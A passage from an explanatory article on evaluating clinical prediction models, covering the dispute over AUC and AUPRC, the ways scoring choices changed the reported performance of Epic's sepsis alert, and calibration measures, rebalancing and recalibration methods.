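Everyone in the dispute accepts that such a PPV matters, but Van Calster and colleagues don't think the AUC is misleading because it fails to reveal it. In their view, the AUC answers a narrower question, which is how well the model separates the sick from the healthy. They argue that people who call the AUC an overestimate confuse the rarity of a disease with the harm of an error, and that the AUPRC is lower because it measures something else. They also object that the AUPRC has no clear interpretation, changes with prevalence, and leaves out true negatives, even though it usually matters in medicine that healthy people are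 left alone.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, went further and worked out how the two areas differ. Both can be written as averages over thresholds *t* set at the scores of the sick patients:

AUC = 1 − average of (share of healthy patients flagged at *t*)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (share of healthy patients flagged at *t* / share of all patients flagged at *t*)

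The only difference between the AUC and the AUPRC that depends on the model is that the AUPRC divides by the share of all patients flagged. That share is tiny at high thresholds, so a false alarm near the top of the ranking lowers the AUPRC far more than one lower down. If a healthy patient ranks first among the 1,000 and a sick one second, swapping them raises the average precision by 0.01. If the sick patient with the 47th-highest score among the sick ranks 400th overall, just below a healthy one, swapping those two raises it by about 0.000006, some 1,700 times less. Either swap raises the AUC by 1/47,500.

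The choice between the AUC and the AUPRC depends mainly on how the model will be used, and little on how rare the disease is. In cancer screening the threshold is low, because a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary follow-up test. The patients the programme misses are the sick ones with low scores, and ranking them higher barely raises the AUPRC. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend the AUC for screening, and also for comparing models when nobody has yet specified a use. They recommend the AUPRC where false positives are very expensive and only the top of the list matters, as when chemists choose a few molecules for costly laboratory tests.

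They also warn that selecting models by AUPRC can be unfair to groups in which the disease is less common. Patients from groups in which it is more common tend to have higher scores, so selecting by AUPRC tends to favor models that improve the ranking within those groups. In a simulation of two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, repeatedly choosing the change that most improved the AUPRC widened the gap between the groups, and in the more realistic version the AUC of the 1% group fell. On four real datasets, results were mixed where the two groups had similar prevalences, and the effect grew as the prevalences diverged. The proof assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated in the group with the lower prevalence, which is true of few models.

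The claim that the AUPRC is better than the AUC for rare outcomes spread without much checking. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found it in 424. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

The endoscopy competition supports the critics of the AUPRC in one respect. The winning team had the highest AUPRC on the full test set, but a different team had the highest at the realistic ratio, even though no team had changed its software. A measure that reverses the order of two models when the mix of patients changes is awkward for comparing them, unless the researchers know the prevalence where the model will be used. If they do, they can report the PPV at their intended threshold, which addresses the original complaint more directly than either area does.

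### Partial AUC

A compromise is the partial AUC, which measures only the part of the area where the sensitivity or the specificity is acceptable. For ADNEX, if sensitivities below 80% are excluded, the partial AUC is 0.14 out of a possible 0.20, or an average specificity of 70% over the remaining range.

Van Calster and colleagues reject this measure too, because it can no longer be read as the chance of ordering a pair correctly and they see no basis for the cut. If a clinic requires at least 90% sensitivity, the number of false alarms it must accept per true one still depends on the prevalence and the specificity. In the endoscopy competition, 90% sensitivity meant about two false alarms per true one on the full test set and about 28 at the realistic ratio. Someone might accept two but not 28. The same problem affects the competition's ranking, which the organisers based on the PPV at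 90% sensitivity.

### Why no AUC makes a model useful

Papers often describe an AUC with a word such as "good" or "excellent". White and colleagues quote three published scales. An AUC of 0.85 is "excellent" on one and "good" on the other two, and 0.65 is "poor" on one and "acceptable" on another. The cut-offs tend to fall at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and White and colleagues found no clear origin or scientific basis for them.

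The cut-offs seem to affect what researchers publish. When White and colleagues plotted the AUC values from the abstracts, there were too many just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and too few just below, thousands of unexpected values in all. Researchers can reach a cut-off by trying many models and reporting the best, by choosing a lucky random split of the data, or by rounding 0.79 up. Journals' preference for impressive results might produce the same pattern, but it also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which accepts unimpressive ones. The analysis cannot identify which papers are at fault, and nobody knows exactly what distribution honest reporting would produce, though it is hard to think of an innocent reason for jumps at round numbers.

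A high AUC can also come from a poor study. *Diabetic Foot Ulcer Classification Models Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Techniques*, a systematic review, found that 51% of the reported AUCs were 0.8 or higher and that all the studies were at high risk of bias. Most had tested the model on the database used to train it.

Even an unbiased AUC from a good study is not enough to decide whether to use a model, because the decision also depends on what clinicians would otherwise do and how bad each error is. The table uses Tests A and B again, both with an AUC of 0.80, at 5% prevalence. It shows the total weighted errors in 1,000 patients, calculated as in the accuracy example, so lower is better.

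| Weight of a missed case | Test A | Test B | Flag nobody | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (act at 50% risk) | 290 | 110 | 50 | 950 |
| 9 (act at 10%) | 330 | 230 | 450 | 950 |
| 49 (act at 2%) | 530 | 830 | 2,450 | 950 |
| 99 (act at 1%) | 780 | 1,580 | 4,950 | 950 |

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, both tests do more harm than flagging nobody. Test B is the best option if a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but treating everyone is better if it is 99 times as bad. Telling these situations apart requires a decision threshold and a comparison with the alternatives, which net benefit provides.

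NICE recommended QRISK3 even though its committee did not think any tool of its kind separated people very well, which is what the AUC measures. Van Calster and colleagues still say every evaluation should report the AUC, along with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the condition.

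## Deciding which predictions and outcomes to score

To calculate an AUC, researchers need one score and one outcome for each patient. Both are easy to find for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, because surgeons use it once and the tissue they remove shows whether the tumour was malignant. A model that monitors patients throughout a hospital stay may score the same person hundreds of times, and researchers have to decide which scores to count and when the illness began.

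The AUC of a sepsis model can depend heavily on which predictions and outcomes are counted. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and it contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of about half of US patients, supplies a model that gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets. Published AUCs for the model's two versions run from 0.47 to 0.94. Differences between hospitals could explain some of that range, but one team produced a range almost as wide at a single hospital by changing which scores it counted.

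### Version 1 and the doctors' own suspicions

In 2021, a University of Michigan team published a test of version 1 of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet had given 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. With alerts set at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the 843 sepsis cases it flagged, only 183 were patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert can help most.

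Epic and the researchers who evaluated its sepsis prediction tool disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers did not accuse Epic of a mistake.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then analyzed 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They used each patient's highest score up to a cut-off point and varied only the cut-off, moving it earlier.

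| Scores counted | AUC | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 | 6% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% |

The top row includes scores from after the patient had met the criteria, when a prediction was no use to anyone. The gap between the second row and the last two needs more explanation, and it comes partly from a sequence like this:

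1. A doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics.
2. The orders enter the patient's record. Version 1 uses antibiotics as an input, so the score rises.
3. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. At Michigan, orders for antibiotics, blood cultures and lactate (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis) came a median of 43 to 55 minutes before this point.
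4. The researchers count the high score as a successful early prediction.

Label leakage occurs when a model's inputs already reflect the clinician's suspicion or treatment, so the model appears to predict what the clinician already knows. In 85% of the sepsis cases, some sign of treatment appeared before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

Leakage explains only part of the fall, because any model has less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. When they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of treatment, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and the AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the simple model's loss of 0.09 reflects how hard early prediction is, leakage accounts for roughly 0.06 of the Epic model's loss of 0.15.

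Epic released version 2 in 2022, though more than 100 health organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025. The new version seems to leak less. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same patients. Counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture lowered version 2's range to 0.80 to 0.90.

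Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. At the Mass General Brigham hospitals, version 2 performed no worse when they stopped counting predictions at the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but its AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order. They conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before doctors recognised sepsis. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the lactate result, since a lactate order was the first sign of treatment in 47% of the Michigan cases.

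### What counts as sepsis, and who counts as a patient

No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying a rule to the hospital record. Dutta and colleagues applied three rules to the same 198,494 encounters: Sepsis-3, which most clinical researchers use; SEP-1, the basis for quality reporting by US hospitals; and the Adult Sepsis Event, a public health surveillance rule.

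| Rule | Encounters with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

The hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3, yet its AUC was highest under SEP-1.

Sepsis-3 also counts only patients for whom somebody eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics, a problem Wong and colleagues acknowledge. If every doctor misses a patient's sepsis, the patient is recorded as not having it, and an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm, even though finding such patients is the main reason for having an alert.

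The choice of patients matters as much as the rule. Emergency visits by people who went home made up 68% of the Mass General Brigham encounters, and very few of those people had sepsis. Including them makes it easier to rank patients by risk. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

### How long a prediction has to come true

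Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested version 1 of the model in two Houston emergency departments. Staff got an alert in 7,183 of 145,885 encounters. Sepsis followed within six hours, the window Epic recommends, in 550 of those, for a PPV of 7.6%. If sepsis at any point in the hospital stay counts, 2,253 of the alerts were right and the PPV is 31%, but half of those correct alerts came after sepsis had begun.

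The six-hour sensitivity of 14.7% also depends on counting 1,703 patients with sepsis as not having it, because their alerts fell outside the window. Dividing the 550 patients with an alert inside the window by all 5,433 patients with sepsis gives 10%.

Wong and colleagues varied the horizon for version 2, after finding the threshold at which the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases before onset in each health system. The upper part of the table counts each encounter once. The lower part counts every score and treats a flagged score as correct if sepsis began within the horizon.

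| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC, per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| PPV, per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUC, per score, 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| AUC, per score, whole stay | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Flagged scores per correct one, 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
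| Flagged scores per correct one, 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Flagged scores per correct one, whole stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

A longer prediction horizon gives each flag more time to come true, so fewer flags are wrong. But the model must also pick out patients who are still days away from falling ill, so the AUC drops. A hospital could quote the best AUC from one horizon and the best false alarm rate from another.

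The thresholds range from 14 to 37, which is a reason not to copy another hospital's setting. Epic's score is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

Wong and colleagues describe the flagged scores as the number of alerts that staff would have to manage or silence to catch one case, but the figures don't quite measure that. The model produces a score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays above the threshold for three hours contributes 12 flagged scores, and one case of sepsis can supply several of the correct ones. The per-encounter PPV more directly gives the number of patients staff would have to examine for each case found, which is about four to eight.

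### Why taking the highest score inflates the result

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored version 2 both per patient and per prediction, using 31,951 hospitalisations, 1,049 of them with sepsis, at three Boston-area hospitals of the Tufts system. The AUC was 0.86 when they counted each patient once and 0.62 when they counted every prediction. At an alert threshold of 25, there were about 6 false alerts for every true one per patient and about 24 per prediction.

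The patient-level method is common in clinical papers. It goes like this:

1. For a patient who developed sepsis, take the highest score from the eight hours before onset. The researchers can pick out those eight hours only because they know when the sepsis began, which nobody at the bedside did.
2. Discard the patient's earlier scores. If the model raised an alert on Monday and the patient developed sepsis on Thursday, the nurse who answered Monday's alert found nothing, but that false alarm disappears from the count.
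3. For a patient without sepsis, take the highest score from the whole stay. Half of these patients at Tufts left within 4.7 hours, after about 19 scores, so they had little time to set off a false alarm.
4. Compare the two sets of highest scores. One high score out of 32 in the eight hours is enough to make a patient with sepsis a success, and ten false alarms in a patient without sepsis count as one.

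The resulting sensitivity is measured over eight hours and the specificity over a whole stay. Tuttle and colleagues accept that each can be interpreted on its own, but argue that an AUC combining them does not correspond to any coherent clinical decision.

Taking the highest score can also push the AUC down. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) ran a different sepsis model on 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. They cut off the records of patients with sepsis at onset, so the patients without sepsis had longer records and more chances of a high score. When the researchers matched the two groups' record lengths, the AUC rose by 0.08. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which group has the longer records. In the Michigan data on version 1, patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of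 5 hours after admission, while the others stayed a median of 86 hours, so the 0.62 and 0.47 in the table above may be somewhat too low.

### What counting every prediction leaves open

At Tufts, the per-prediction method started two hours after admission. Every hour, the researchers took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. They calculated an AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

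Each of these steps could have been done differently. An alert nine hours before sepsis counts as a false alarm under an eight-hour horizon, even though doctors would want it. Long stays can also dominate the result because they produce more scores. The median encounter produced 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. Researchers have to decide whether a patient who stays a month should count more than one who stays a day. Do and colleagues weighted the scores to even out the influence of long and short stays.

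Such choices probably explain part of the unusually large drop at Tufts. Going from one score per encounter to every score lowered the AUC by 0.24 there, but by only 0.03 to 0.07 at the four health systems with a four-hour horizon and 0.05 at Mass General Brigham with an eight-hour one. Tufts used the general version of the model, while the other hospitals had tuned theirs on their own patients. The hour-by-hour average also compares patients only with others who have been in hospital equally long. Both alerts and sepsis were most common early in the stay (72% of cases began within 12 hours), and that pattern would raise a single AUC over all hours. Whether it should count in the model's favor depends on whether staff already know that new arrivals are at the highest risk.

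Counting each patient once is still reasonable for some purposes. Wong and colleagues suggest that a prediction horizon covering the whole hospital stay suits steps that staff take only once and whose exact hour matters less, such as putting a patient on a sepsis watch list.

### Muting repeat alerts

Staff who receive many false alerts start to ignore them, so hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early, which mutes the alert that would have come at the right time. The simulation may exaggerate the harm, because when the first alert is correct, muting also removes the correct repeats, which lowers the score even though staff have already been warned.

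Muting reduces the workload. In the Berlin study, with the threshold set to find 80% of cases, the model raised 0.55 alarms per hour for each patient without sepsis, and a four-hour mute cut this to 0.14. On a ward with 20 such patients, alarms would fall from 11 an hour to about 3. In the simulation by Wong and colleagues, an eight-hour mute also removed a large share of the alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

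### What to fix before scoring

Researchers should settle the following points before they see any results, because otherwise they can try several combinations and report the one with the highest AUC.

1. **The decision supported.** An alert that sends a nurse to the bedside costs a visit every time it fires, so every alert should count. A list that a team reviews once a day can be scored by patient.
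2. **The moment of prediction.** Only scores from before clinicians acted show whether the model adds anything. The evaluation should also cover patients who fall ill before the model can score them. Epic advises against using version 2's scores in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, and for this reason Wong and colleagues excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. A hospital that wants to know how many cases the alert will catch should count these as missed.
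3. **The time horizon.** It should be long enough for staff to do something and short enough that they would do it now. At Tufts, the median warning time for the cases that the model flagged was two hours.
4. **The outcome definition.** This includes the rule for dating the onset. Doctors' review of the full records is the usual standard, and researchers can at least check a sample against it.
5. **The unit counted.** This may be patients, stays, predictions or alerts. Scores from one patient resemble each other, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole stays or patients, as Dutta and colleagues did.
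6. **The alert rule.** This means the threshold, the length of any mute and the way the alert reaches staff. In the Houston emergency departments, the alert appeared only when somebody opened the patient's chart, so the time at which the score crossed the threshold was not necessarily the time at which anyone knew.

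## Checking whether predicted risks match observed rates

After choosing which predictions and outcomes to score, researchers can check the model's calibration, meaning how well its predicted risks match observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the event.

Suppose two models score the same 1,000 patients, 38 of whom fall ill. Model A gives 100 patients a risk of 20%, and 20 of them fall ill. It gives the other 900 a risk of 2%, and 18 of them fall ill. Model B gives the same two groups risks of 40% and 4%. Both models have an AUC of 0.72, because doubling every risk leaves the order of the patients unchanged. But B predicts 76 events where 38 occur. At a 30% treatment threshold, A flags nobody, while B flags 100 patients whose true risk is 20%. Clinicians who treat at that threshold accept about 2.3 unnecessary treatments for each necessary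 one, but following B would lead to four.

### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe four levels, from the loosest to the strictest.

| Level | What has to be true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the overall event rate | Observed-to-expected ratio, calibration intercept |
| Weak | The risks are also neither too extreme nor too bunched together | Calibration slope, with the intercept |
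| Moderate | Among patients given any particular risk, that share have the event | Smoothed calibration plot |
| Strong | The same holds for every combination of patient characteristics | No practical check |

The observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) divides the number of events by the sum of the predicted risks. A ratio below 1 means the predicted risks are too high on average. The ratio is 38/76, or 0.5, for Model B, and it was 1.23 for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. The ratio is imprecise when there are few events. Model A's ratio is exactly 1, but with 38 events the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.4.

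The intercept and slope come from a small regression on the log odds (the odds of a 20% risk are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25):

log odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log odds of the predicted risk

To get the calibration intercept, researchers fix *b* at 1 and estimate *a*, which should be 0. A negative value means the predicted risks are too high. To get the calibration slope, they estimate *a* and *b* together and report *b*, which should be 1. Model B has an intercept of −0.85 and a slope of 0.90.

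A slope below 1 means that the predicted risks are too extreme (too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones). With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept *a* of 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and patients with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%. A slope above 1 means that the predicted risks are too close to the average.

There are never enough patients to check strong calibration. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 kinds of patient. Measuring a 20% event rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 patients, so checking every kind would take roughly 256,000. Real models also use inputs with many possible values, such as age and blood pressure. *Calibration* calls strong calibration "utopic", and *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) cites the argument that moderate calibration should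 be the goal instead.

### Drawing and reading a calibration plot

A calibration plot has the predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed event rate on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Model A's two groups lie on the diagonal, at (2%, 2%) and (20%, 20%), while Model B's lie below it, at (4%, 2%) and (40%, 20%). Predicted risks are too high where points fall below the diagonal and too low where they fall above it. When the calibration slope is under 1, the curve is flatter than the diagonal and usually crosses it.

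The traditional method divides patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk and plots each group's observed event rate against its average predicted risk. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, warn that researchers can manipulate the plot by changing the number of groups. They recommend a smoothed curve, which estimates the event rate at each predicted risk from patients with similar risks. They also recommend a confidence band, a square plot with undistorted axes, and a histogram of the predicted risks underneath.

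One example is a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, tested on 38,642 patients, 2,716 of whom died. Its observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio was 1.01, which looks almost perfect, but its calibration slope was 0.72. The smoothed curve follows the diagonal up to a predicted risk of about 15% and falls below it after 20%. Plotting ten groups of patients instead would have hidden most of this, because nine of the points lie below 20% and the tenth averages everyone else at about 40%. A second model, which predicts the recurrence of breast cancer, had the opposite problem, with a slope of 1.10 but an O:E ratio of 1.27. Reporting only the slope or only the O:E ratio would have misled readers about one of the two models.

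*Calibration* cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. At the 3.8% event rate in the example, that takes about 5,300 patients. For smaller datasets, *Calibration* describes reporting only the intercept and slope as defensible.

### Numbers that summarise calibration

Four summary numbers are common, and each leaves out some information. The table gives two of them, the expected calibration error and the Brier score, along with the AUC and a scaled Brier score. It covers Models A and B and a model that gives all 1,000 patients the average risk of 3.8%.

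| | Model A | Model B | Average risk for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.038 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0336 | 0.0380 | 0.0366 |
| Scaled Brier score | 8% | −4% | 0% |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the usual choice in machine learning. It sorts patients into bins by predicted risk and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of patients in the bin) × |average predicted risk − observed rate|

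For Model B, the ECE is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.038. The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model predicts a 12% risk for 500 patients, of whom 18% fall ill, and an 18% risk for another 500, of whom 12% fall ill. The model ranks the two groups in the wrong order, but with ten bins of equal width its ECE is 0, because all 1,000 patients are in the 10% to 20% bin, where the average prediction and the observed rate are both 15%. With twenty bins of equal width, the ECE is 0.06.

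Using many bins can instead make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. If each bin holds ten patients with a true risk of 10%, chance alone gives such a model an ECE of about 0.07. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes the choice of bin number as a trade-off between bias and variance, and reports that bins with equal numbers of patients are less biased than bins of equal width. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can estimate the underlying error reliably without some assumptions. In one test of a language model's stated confidence, *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins.

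An ECE pooled over several diagnoses can also hide errors in individual ones. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive care patients. One model that combined medical records with chest X-rays had a pooled ECE of about 2 percentage points, but they found severe miscalibration for individual conditions, especially rare ones. Their method probably exaggerates this miscalibration because they scored patients with and without a condition separately, and even a correct 20% risk looks far too low in a group where everyone has the disease.

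**The integrated calibration index (ICI)** is the average distance between each patient's predicted risk and the smoothed curve at that point. It needs no bins, but it depends on the smoothing method. It also gives little weight to errors that affect few people. The heart attack model had an ICI of only 0.017, though its highest risks were 5 to 30 points too high.

**The Brier score** is the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, scored as 0 or 1:

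Brier score = average of (predicted risk − outcome)²

The Brier score is a proper measure, and in the table Model B does worse on it than giving everyone the average risk, even though B ranks patients much better. But *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) explains that a low score doesn't prove good calibration. The score also depends on how common the event is. Giving everyone the average risk scores 0.25 when half the patients have the event and 0.09 when a tenth do. Model A's 0.034 therefore looks four times as good as ADNEX's 0.133, although ADNEX separates patients far better. Even correct predictions don't usually score 0, since a correct 20% risk adds 0.16 on average. The scaled version measures the improvement over giving everyone the average risk, and it is about 47% for ADNEX and 8% for Model A.

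**The Hosmer-Lemeshow test** compares observed and expected events, usually in ten risk groups:

statistic = sum over groups of (observed − expected)² / (expected × (1 − average predicted risk))

For Model B's two groups, the statistic is 26 and the p-value is tiny. Suppose B were tested on only 100 patients, with two events among the ten given a 40% risk and two among the 90 given 4%. The model would be as wrong as before, but the statistic would be 2.4 and the p-value about 0.3, which a developer could report as "no evidence of poor calibration". In a very large study, even a trivial error would be statistically significant. The p-value also does not show whether the risks are too high or too low. Van Calster and colleagues call the test outdated, and Riley and colleagues also reject it.

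### Models with similar AUCs and different risks

Models A and B are invented, but similar pairs are in use. *Calibration* reports a comparison of QRISK2 with the older Framingham score in two million British patients. Framingham had the slightly higher AUC, 0.776 against 0.771. At the 20% threshold then usual, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and QRISK2 selected 110. QRISK2 was well calibrated and Framingham overestimated risk, so a doctor who chose by AUC would have treated nearly twice as many men.

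*Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied three equations for the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke to 79,497 people in China. The C-index is a version of the AUC for events that happen over time.

| | C-index, women | O:E, women | C-index, men | O:E, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCE (US, 2013) | 0.735 | 0.85 | 0.675 | 0.65 |
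| China-PAR (China, 2016) | 0.738 | 0.52 | 0.685 | 0.82 |
| PREVENT (US, 2023) | 0.737 | 1.03 | 0.685 | 1.29 |

The equations have nearly the same C-index. In women, the one with the highest C-index predicted almost twice as many events as occurred. (Li and colleagues call this a 48% overestimate because they divide the excess by the predicted number.) PREVENT's predictions were nearly right for women and much too low for men. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (2025), a study of 298,276 American patients, found similar C statistics for PREVENT and PCE, but calibration slopes close to 1 for PREVENT and well below 1 for PCE.

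Calibration depends on the type of model as well as the population. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, built five models from the same six predictors to detect blood clots in the leg, using 6,087 patients. The AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.84. Two of the machine learning models were clearly miscalibrated, one predicting risks that were too high and the other risks that were too low. These results probably overstate the performance of all five models, because the researchers tested them on the same patients they had used to build them.

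They judged a third machine learning model, a neural network, to be well calibrated from its plot. But doctors act on a risk of 2% for this condition, and about 5% of the patients whom the network put below 2% had a clot, so its lowest predicted risks must have been too low. An error of three percentage points is almost invisible on a plot that runs from 0 to 100%, so the part around the decision threshold is worth enlarging.

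### Why risks go wrong

An overfitted model, one that has learned chance patterns, gives risks that are too extreme. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, measured this in simulated patients whose true risks were known. With 200 patients and a 10% event rate, a logistic regression designed for small samples had a median calibration slope between 0.72 and 0.75. Even with 3,000 patients, the best models got the average, intercept and slope close to the truth in only 63% to 83% of samples when the event rate was 10% or 30%, and in 35% to 50% when it was 3%. Tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on millions of simulated tables, helped mainly in the smallest samples.

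A model built where a disease is common tends to give risks that are too high where it is rare. In the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, the C-index stayed at 0.81 as the event rate fell, but the calibration intercept of a model that was never updated moved further from zero at each check. The error is not always in the expected direction. *Calibration* describes a model for predicting blocked coronary arteries. The model was built on patients of whom 31% had the disease. In Innsbruck 44% had it, so the predicted risks should have been too low, but they were too high.

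Effective treatment lowers the event rate, so an older model begins to overestimate risk. Correcting this can be a mistake when doctors use the model to decide whether to prescribe that treatment, because they need to know the patient's risk without it. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (2025) reports that the older PCE equation overestimated risk in the whole population but was close to right among patients not taking statins, except in the highest-risk tenth. PREVENT underestimated the risk of these untreated patients, so PCE was the better guide for prescribing statins even though it looked worse overall. The comparison is imperfect because people who do not take statins differ in other ways from those who do.

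When a disease is rare, developers often rebalance the training data by discarding healthy patients, duplicating sick ones or creating artificial sick ones (a method called SMOTE) until half the patients in the data have the disease. If 4% of the patients have it, discarding healthy ones until the groups are equal multiplies everyone's predicted odds by 96/4, or 24. A true risk of 4% becomes a predicted risk of 50%, and a true risk of 1% becomes 20%.

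Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested all three rebalancing methods on ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients. In a dataset where 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, discarding healthy people left one model's AUC at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. Its calibration intercept fell by 3.2, which corresponds to a roughly 24-fold rise in the predicted odds. Across the ten datasets, rebalancing did not systematically improve AUC, and it worsened calibration. AUC clearly improved only for low blood sugar in intensive care, from 0.88 to 0.91, and the Brier score there rose sevenfold.

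Researchers disagree about whether recalibration can undo the damage that resampling does to predicted risks. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that discarding healthy cases raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.008 to 0.395 on a dataset where they outnumbered sick cases 70 to 1. Liu says that one recalibration step eliminates the damage, but the largest reduction in ECE was 66%. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites simulations in which recalibration could not always repair the damage. Part of the explanation is that discarding healthy patients multiplies all the odds by a known factor, which can be divided out, whereas SMOTE also distorts the characteristics of the sick patients. It is safer to leave the data alone and lower the decision threshold, which improved sensitivity just as much in the studies the review cites.

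### Repairing the risks

Recalibration adjusts a model's predicted risks to match the rates observed in a new population without changing how it ranks patients. Of the three usual methods, those that can change the risks more also need more data.

An intercept update multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, chosen so that the predicted total matches the observed one. For Model B the factor is 0.43, which turns 40% into 22% and 4% into 1.8%. The total is now right, but the high risks are still slightly too high and the low ones slightly too low.

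Logistic recalibration, called Platt scaling in machine learning, changes the slope as well. It puts each predicted risk through the regression above and uses the result as the new risk. For Model B, *a* is −1.02 and *b* is 0.90, and the risks become exactly 20% and 2%. The fit is perfect only because Model B gives two different risks. With a real model, any bends in the calibration curve remain.

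Isotonic regression can follow such bends in the calibration curve. It sorts patients by predicted risk and replaces each risk with the observed rate among neighbouring patients, merging neighbours wherever the rate would otherwise fall as predicted risk rises. The new risks therefore rise in steps. In a small sample, a step may include only a handful of patients, and if none of them had the event, they all get a risk of 0%. Merging can also create ties, which slightly alter the AUC.

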